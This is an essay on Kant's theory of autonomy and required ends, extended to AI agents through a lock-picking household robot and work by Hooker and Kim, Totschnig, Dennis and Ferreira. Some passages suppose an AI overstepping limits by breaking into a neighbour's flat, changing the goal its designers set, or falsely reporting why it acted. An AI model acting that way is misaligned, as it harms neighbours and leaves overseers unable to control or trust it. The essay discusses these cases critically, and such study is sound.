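The burglary fails the universal-law test because Irena steals things in order to keep them, and if everyone took whatever they wanted, nobody could count on keeping anything. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, likewise say that theft normally fails this kind of test. The result depends on her reason for stealing, though. If she stole only for the thrill and left the silver in the garden, she might still get the thrill in a world where everyone did the same. A better objection in that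 case is that she treats the owners merely as means to her excitement. Hooker and Kim's separate principle, which forbids plans that interfere with other people's plans, would cover it.

Kant might deny that Irena is as strong as she looks. He calls it offensive to ask whether great crimes take more strength of mind than great virtues. In his view, strength of mind requires health and self-control, whereas great crimes are paroxysms, like fits of madness. That may be true of a murder committed in a rage, but Irena plans for months and gives up wine before a job. Kant would do better to grant that she has self-control but say that she lacks moral perfection, because she does not let duty decide what she uses her self-control for.

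Emil spends all his free time collecting Victorian postage stamps. His end is permissible, and in pursuing it he has learned German and a good deal about the chemistry of ink. He has also adopted the end of self-perfection if he thinks he should develop his powers and has chosen stamps as his way of doing it, but not if his principle is to learn only what helps the collection. Under that principle he would still develop some of his capacities, unlike Kant's idle man, but he would have decided in advance never to be fit for any other end. Kant's maxim is to prepare for ends one cannot foresee, so the duty excludes that principle but allows him to collect stamps.

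Emil does something worse if he ignores his brother's letters from hospital because there is an auction on. The objection to this comes from the duty to make other people's happiness an end, and has nothing to do with his abilities.

Felix lives only for pleasure, but he still develops his abilities. He skis, cooks, and has learned French to read Proust, because he finds that trained tastes give more enjoyment. Under Kant's duty of natural perfection, his only fault is his reason for doing this. He would give it all up for a pill that felt better, whereas Kant thinks that people should develop their abilities whether or not they benefit.

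The stronger objections to Felix come from Kant's other requirements. Moral perfection requires him to strive to make the thought of duty a sufficient motive, but he keeps promises only when breaking them would spoil his evening. Kant also requires him to make other people's happiness his end, but he is generous because he likes cheerful company, and he stays away when a friend's grief bores him. Felix need not give up enjoying himself, since Kant says that a maxim of sacrificing one's own happiness and true needs for other people's would contradict itself as a universal law.

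### Autonomy or morality

An opponent could accept all these verdicts but say that they come from morality rather than autonomy. On this view, Irena runs her own life more than most people do, but she lacks decency.

Kant would reply that the law a free will gives itself is the moral law. In the *Groundwork*, he says that a free will and a will under moral laws are the same. But if being autonomous means obeying the moral law, Irena is not autonomous when she steals, and it becomes unclear why anyone should hold her responsible.

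Hooker and Kim argue that behaviour is an action only if it can be explained both by causes, such as events in the brain, and by the agent's reasons. A hiccup has only causes, while holding one's breath to stop the hiccups has both. They also argue that reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent, and that ethical principles are simply conditions of coherence. On this view, nobody can act both autonomously and unethically.

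This would class Irena's burglaries with her hiccups, which is hard to believe, because a detective who understood her reasons could work out which house she would choose next. Hooker and Kim say that reasons need not be good or convincing to explain an action, but they also require that the agent could consistently suppose everyone acting on those reasons. That requirement is much stricter than explanation needs. People often act on reasons that conflict, as when someone saves for retirement despite being sure he will die young.

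Dieter Schönecker offers a better answer in a chapter of Kim and Schönecker's *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). On his reading of Kant, even a scoundrel has an autonomous will, because he too wants, to some extent, to be good. Schönecker distinguishes this will, which every human being has, from the good will that a person shows when she acts from duty. Irena still has an autonomous will on the night of a burglary, though she does not show a good will then.

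This fits a footnote in the Doctrine of Virtue, where Kant writes that everyone who breaks the moral law, however depraved, does so unwillingly and with some resistance and self-disgust. He is surely too optimistic about some criminals. But the reading explains how autonomy can limit what Irena *ought* to choose while leaving her able to choose otherwise, so that others can still blame her.

Those who deny that autonomy limits which ends may be chosen are right about the everyday sense of the word, since a burglar can run his own life. But Kant claims that a person who acts only on what she happens to want is governed by her wants and so does not govern herself. Someone who thinks that reason has no law of its own will reject this claim, because a person would then have only her wants to govern her.

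### Required ends and free choice

A required end may still seem to limit a person's freedom. Kant's main reply is that she constrains herself, and that doing so expresses her freedom. He also distinguishes autonomy from *autocracy*, the power to master inclinations that resist the law. Finite holy beings, who could not even be tempted to break the law, would need only autonomy, but human beings need autocracy as well. When Sam makes himself go to his reading class, he overcomes his boredom, which on Kant's view never had the authority to decide whether he should go.

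Hooker and Kim compare ethics with arithmetic. A child who says that two and two make five, and boasts that this is his autonomous choice, has misunderstood autonomy. Few people would say that arithmetic restricts his freedom of thought. The comparison shows that a rational standard need not be outside interference. But beliefs aim at truth, and a critic will deny that choosing an end aims at anything similar.

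Arithmetic also gives one right answer, while Kant leaves most ends optional. Grammar is closer in this respect because it excludes some sentences but lets people decide what to say. However, no rule of grammar requires anyone to say a particular thing, so grammar has no equivalent of a required end. Neither comparison therefore does much to support Kant's more demanding claim that reason can require an end as well as forbid one, which has to rest on his own arguments.

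### If choosing an end makes it valuable

Some Kantians hold that ends have value because people choose them. *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* (Erkan, 2025) sets out Christine Korsgaard's version of this view. When Emil pursues a stamp, for example, he treats it as worth having. Its value depends on his choice, so he must regard himself as able to confer value. He has this ability because he is a rational agent, so he must accept that other rational agents have the same ability and the same worth as he does.

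Korsgaard's view forbids some ends, even though it holds that choosing something makes it valuable. When Irena steals a necklace, she treats the owner's choice to keep it as counting for nothing, although that choice comes from the same power that supposedly gives value to her own. The view is generous about optional ends, since Emil does not have to prove that stamps are important. It is less clear that it requires self-perfection, because a person can value her power to choose without extending it.

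Erkan discusses three critics of the argument. Andrea Sangiovanni objects that it takes the value of rationality for granted. Paul Guyer thinks it leads to a regress. If someone tells Irena that she must value her agency to be an agent, she can ask why she should care about being one. In Guyer's view, the explanation has to stop at the value of freedom, which he thinks Kant took as basic. Rae Langton argues that things can have instrumental value without anyone to value them.

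Guyer's alternative would keep the limit on ends but base it on the value of freedom. If freedom is valuable in itself, Irena has a reason not to override other people's choices, whatever she thinks of her own agency. Sangiovanni's objection is more serious. Perhaps Irena cannot help *treating* her power of choice as valuable, but that would not make it valuable, and nothing would follow about the owner of the necklace.

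Erkan responds by revising Korsgaard's account into a "weak substantive, relational" view of autonomy. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) contrast substantive theories with procedural ones. On a procedural theory, Irena is autonomous if she acts on desires that she wants to have, whatever they are, while on a substantive theory she must also act on the right values. Following the philosopher Paul Formosa, they class Kant's theory as substantive and mention a common complaint about such theories, that nobody can say which values are right; Kant does at least offer a test for this.

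### Whether Kant narrows the good too far

Critics who prefer Aristotle think that Kantian autonomy makes the good depend too much on the will. They point out that thick fur is good for a polar bear whatever any rational being chooses. They also argue that what is good to pursue depends on what kind of creature one is. Friendship is good for human beings but might be of no use to a rational fish, so a law for all rational beings could hardly explain why people should have friends.

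Fur is good for polar bears, which is a problem for the theory that all goodness comes from rational choice. But the argument for limits on ends does not depend on that theory. A Kantian can accept the example and still hold that some ends are impermissible.

The point about human nature is stronger, but Kant allows for it to some extent. He bases the duty to help others on the fact that people need help, and natural perfection covers only human powers. A rational being that needed nothing from anyone might have different duties. Friendship, though, is not one of the two ends Kant names. A Kantian has to derive it from them or call it optional, and an Aristotelian will think both treatments miss why people want friends. This gap is a good reason not to use Kant's two required ends as a complete guide to living well, but it does not show that the ends he forbids are permissible or that the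 two he requires are optional.

### A forbidden goal that promises high progress

An engineer can also divide an agent's goals into forbidden, mandatory and optional ones. Suppose a household robot uses the CURIOUS formula to choose what to practise, making a fifth of its choices at random. Its four goals are folding laundry, loading the dishwasher, watering the plants, and picking the lock on the neighbour's front door. It has mastered watering and is improving slowly at the laundry and the dishwasher, while its success rate on the lock is rising fast.

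The designer does not want the robot practising on the neighbour's door. She could subtract a penalty of 0.30 from that goal's progress, or remove the goal. The table shows the share of practice each goal would get.

| Goal | Absolute progress | No limit | Penalty | Goal removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the neighbour's lock | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Fold laundry | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
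| Load the dishwasher | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Water the plants | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Without a limit, the robot spends over two thirds of its practice on the lock. The penalty discourages the goal, but the robot's progress is high enough to outweigh it. Only removing the goal works as a prohibition, since no amount of progress can then bring it back. Kant's limits resemble removal in this respect, because burglary would be just as wrong however exciting Irena found it.

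Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, builds a prohibition of this kind into a formal model of AI agents. A policy first fixes the set of permitted behaviours, and the agent then selects

choice = the behaviour *b* in the permitted set with the highest value V(*b*)

The set always includes waiting and doing nothing, so the agent always has an alternative to a forbidden action. This matches Kant's division between forbidden and optional ends. A person may choose as she likes among the maxims that pass the universal-law test, and how much she would enjoy acting on the others is irrelevant.

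Removing goals from a list cannot make an agent pursue any that remain, so mandatory goals need an additional rule, such as one guaranteeing first aid a tenth of the robot's practice. Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, finds that existing systems mostly use values to restrict the pursuit of goals and seldom to adopt new ones. One design gives an autonomous weapon an "ethical governor" that can veto its choice of targets. Another goes further and can direct a robot to consider options it had not evaluated. Dennis sees no reason in principle why values could not also lead a system to adopt goals.

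### Filters and reasons

A filter on goals depends on how the designer describes them. If she deletes "pick the neighbour's lock", the robot may still have the goal "open the door at the end of the corridor", which is the neighbour's door.

Hooker and Kim describe a similar problem with a self-driving ambulance. Its designer wants it to use the siren on non-emergency trips to save time, and writes a separate rule for each pair of addresses and each hour of the day. Each rule is so narrow that drivers wouldn't change their behavior if every ambulance followed it, so each passes the universal test. But the real reason behind all the rules is to save time, and if every ambulance used its siren for that reason, drivers would start to ignore sirens and no time would be saved. Hooker and Kim conclude that the test must apply to the real reason in its full generality.

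The household robot's real reason, if it had one, would be something like "practise on anything where my results are changing, no matter who owns it". Banning the robot from opening certain doors would not change this principle.

Suppose the neighbour locks herself out and asks the robot to open her door. If the designer has removed that goal, the robot cannot help. Someone who understood why the lock was off limits would realise that the reason no longer applied, because the owner had agreed. The same person would refuse to make a secret copy of the neighbour's key, even if nobody had mentioned keys.

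A designer could add an exception for consent and a ban on copying keys, and with enough work she might produce a robot that did the right thing in every case anyone thought to test. The difference between a filter and a reason lies in what explains the robot's behaviour, and may not be visible in the behaviour itself. Hooker and Kim give the example of a driver who avoids a bridge where she once had an accident. If the memory simply makes her turn off earlier, it is a cause of her behaviour. If she avoids the bridge because driving over it makes her nervous and she dislikes feeling nervous, she has a reason, and anyone, including her, can ask whether it is a good one.

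Hooker and Kim likewise regard the output of a robot's neural network as a cause of what the robot does, not a reason for it. To be autonomous, a machine would have to produce reasons for its actions and check them against ethical principles. This would require beliefs about the world, such as how drivers would respond if every ambulance misused its siren, but not feelings or sympathy. Until such machines exist, Hooker and Kim would apply the principles to the designers. If the household robot broke into the flat next door, whoever let it choose what to practise based only on its progress would be at fault.

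The requirement to produce reasons is a sensible minimum but probably not sufficient. A language model could write that it left the lock alone because the door belongs to someone else, when a filter had already blocked it from opening the lock.

### Doing right because it is right

Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, sets a higher standard. Wright argues that designers can program a machine to do what is right, but not to choose freely to do so *because* it is right. A machine may have several incentives, but it always follows whichever best satisfies its performance measures and cannot decide for itself which one to treat as its reason. On this account, the household robot would never be autonomous in Kant's sense, even if it always left the lock alone.

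Wright's objection fits the robot well, since the formula leaves the robot nothing to decide, but the objection is less secure as a claim about every possible machine. If the point is that a machine's design determines what it does, it resembles the argument that prior causes determine what people do, which threatens human autonomy too. Wright would need to explain why no program could do what people do when they decide that a motive such as fear is not a good enough reason.

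Wright is mainly concerned with AI systems that infer what people want, and the proposal shows why limits on ends matter for them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell suggests that such systems treat a person's objectives as preferences over complete future lives. Wright objects that people can also have reasons to set certain ends, such as helping others, and can fail to do what they know they should. Suppose Sam fears the pain of an operation he needs, so he refuses it. A system that considered only preferences might infer that he "really" wants the operation and manipulate him into having it. Wright wants the system to respect his refusal first, and then help him with his fear.

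Schönecker also thinks that machines could follow Kant's law without acting from duty, but for a different reason. He thinks a machine could be built to run the universal-law test, and such a machine might sort ends into forbidden and permitted quite accurately. But he argues that human beings recognise the law as binding through a feeling of respect. Irena knows through reason *what* she ought not to do, and she grasps through the feeling that she really ought not to do it. A computer has no feelings, so it cannot understand this "ought".

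Schönecker supports this with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary, a scientist, knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Similarly, he thinks, a machine could have all the facts about duty and still lack what a person knows by feeling respect.

Kant's holy beings are a problem for this argument, since they would do right without feeling constrained. Perhaps a machine that always followed the moral law would be holy. Schönecker answers that holy beings have a will and computers do not, but he admits that it is hard to say what willing the good would mean without moral feelings. He also concedes that computers might one day have feelings, since minds seem to have evolved from unconscious matter, but thinks this very unlikely because computers are primitive compared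 with a brain. That is a weak basis for a lasting conclusion, since computers keep getting more complex.

If Schönecker is right, a filter could never become a limit that the robot itself recognised, however good its reasoning. Hooker and Kim would disagree, because they hold that coherent reasons are enough. Kant's texts support Schönecker's account of how human beings experience duty. They give less support to the claim that no other kind of being could recognise duty differently, since Kant allows for at least one kind that would.

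### Accounts of autonomy that leave ends open

Several writers on AI define autonomy without limiting which ends an agent may choose. Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, begin with a radical definition, under which a "truly autonomous" agent decides everything alone, without ethics or regard for human needs. They observe that such an agent would be useless and perhaps dangerous, so they propose a weaker definition that equates autonomy with being autotelic, or setting one's own goals.

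By this definition, the household robot could be autonomous while picking the lock. Any limit has to come from outside. Sigaud and colleagues suggest that people could influence an agent by teaching it, through how it represents or samples goals. They take children as their model, since parents can influence children without fully controlling them. They note that children gradually turn their parents' guidance into private speech and then into thought, and come to judge their own behaviour much as a tutor would.

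Kant would not regard the radical agent as autonomous, because a will without any law is not governing itself. He also would not think that a rule becomes self-given just because a child has absorbed it. But a rule can be self-given even if it came from a teacher. Once Ruth understands why she should keep her promises, it no longer matters who first told her to.

Totschnig comes closer to Kant by requiring a fully autonomous agent to decide on its own goal. He argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world would probably change the goal its designers had given it. It might reinterpret the goal. For example, an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible would have to decide whether a bent wire is still a paper clip when there is no paper left to clip. It would also know that goals depend on values, and would keep a goal only if it found it justified.

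Totschnig expects this to happen whether values come from the objective world, from reason, from evolution or from the agent's own will. If they come from reason, as Kant thought, the agent would find some goals forbidden, but if they come from its own will, nothing would stop it from devoting itself to opening other people's locks. Totschnig himself asks how anyone can be confident that the law such an agent chose would include respect for human beings. Full autonomy in his sense therefore does not guarantee any limits on an agent's ends.

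Dennis questions whether an agent must be able to change its final goal to be fully autonomous. She suggests that an AI that served humanity by flexibly taking up and dropping other goals might qualify, even if serving humanity remained its final goal. Kant's view gives her some support, since the moral law never changes and Ruth is autonomous even though she cannot revise it. But Ruth is autonomous because the law comes from her own reason. A final goal that a designer has merely installed does not meet that condition, and letting the agent replace it at random would not help.

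Adewumi and colleagues define fully autonomous AI as AI that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight, and argue that nobody should build it. The household robot is a mild example of what worries them. But autonomy in Kant's sense is compatible with oversight, so their argument is not an objection to it. For example, a surgeon who does her duty because it is her duty can still have colleagues check her work.

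Ferreira defines autonomy entirely by who retains authority. An agent is *delegated* if someone holds a mandate over it, meaning a revocable authorisation that sets out what it may do on their behalf. If nobody does, it is autonomous, even if its goals came from someone else. A program that plays games against itself is autonomous by this definition, while an assistant that decides for itself when to act is still delegated if its user holds a mandate over it. Ferreira treats ownership separately, because even an autonomous agent should have an identifiable owner who can shut it down.

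Ferreira's distinction is useful for deciding who must answer for the household robot. If its owner has authorised it to do chores, breaking into the flat next door exceeds the mandate, whoever or whatever generated the goal. But the distinction has little to do with Kantian autonomy. The choir can tell Ruth what to play and can replace her, so in Ferreira's terms she is a delegated agent when she accompanies it. She is still autonomous in Kant's sense. If the choir asked her to help cheat ticket buyers, she ought to refuse, despite its authority over the programme.
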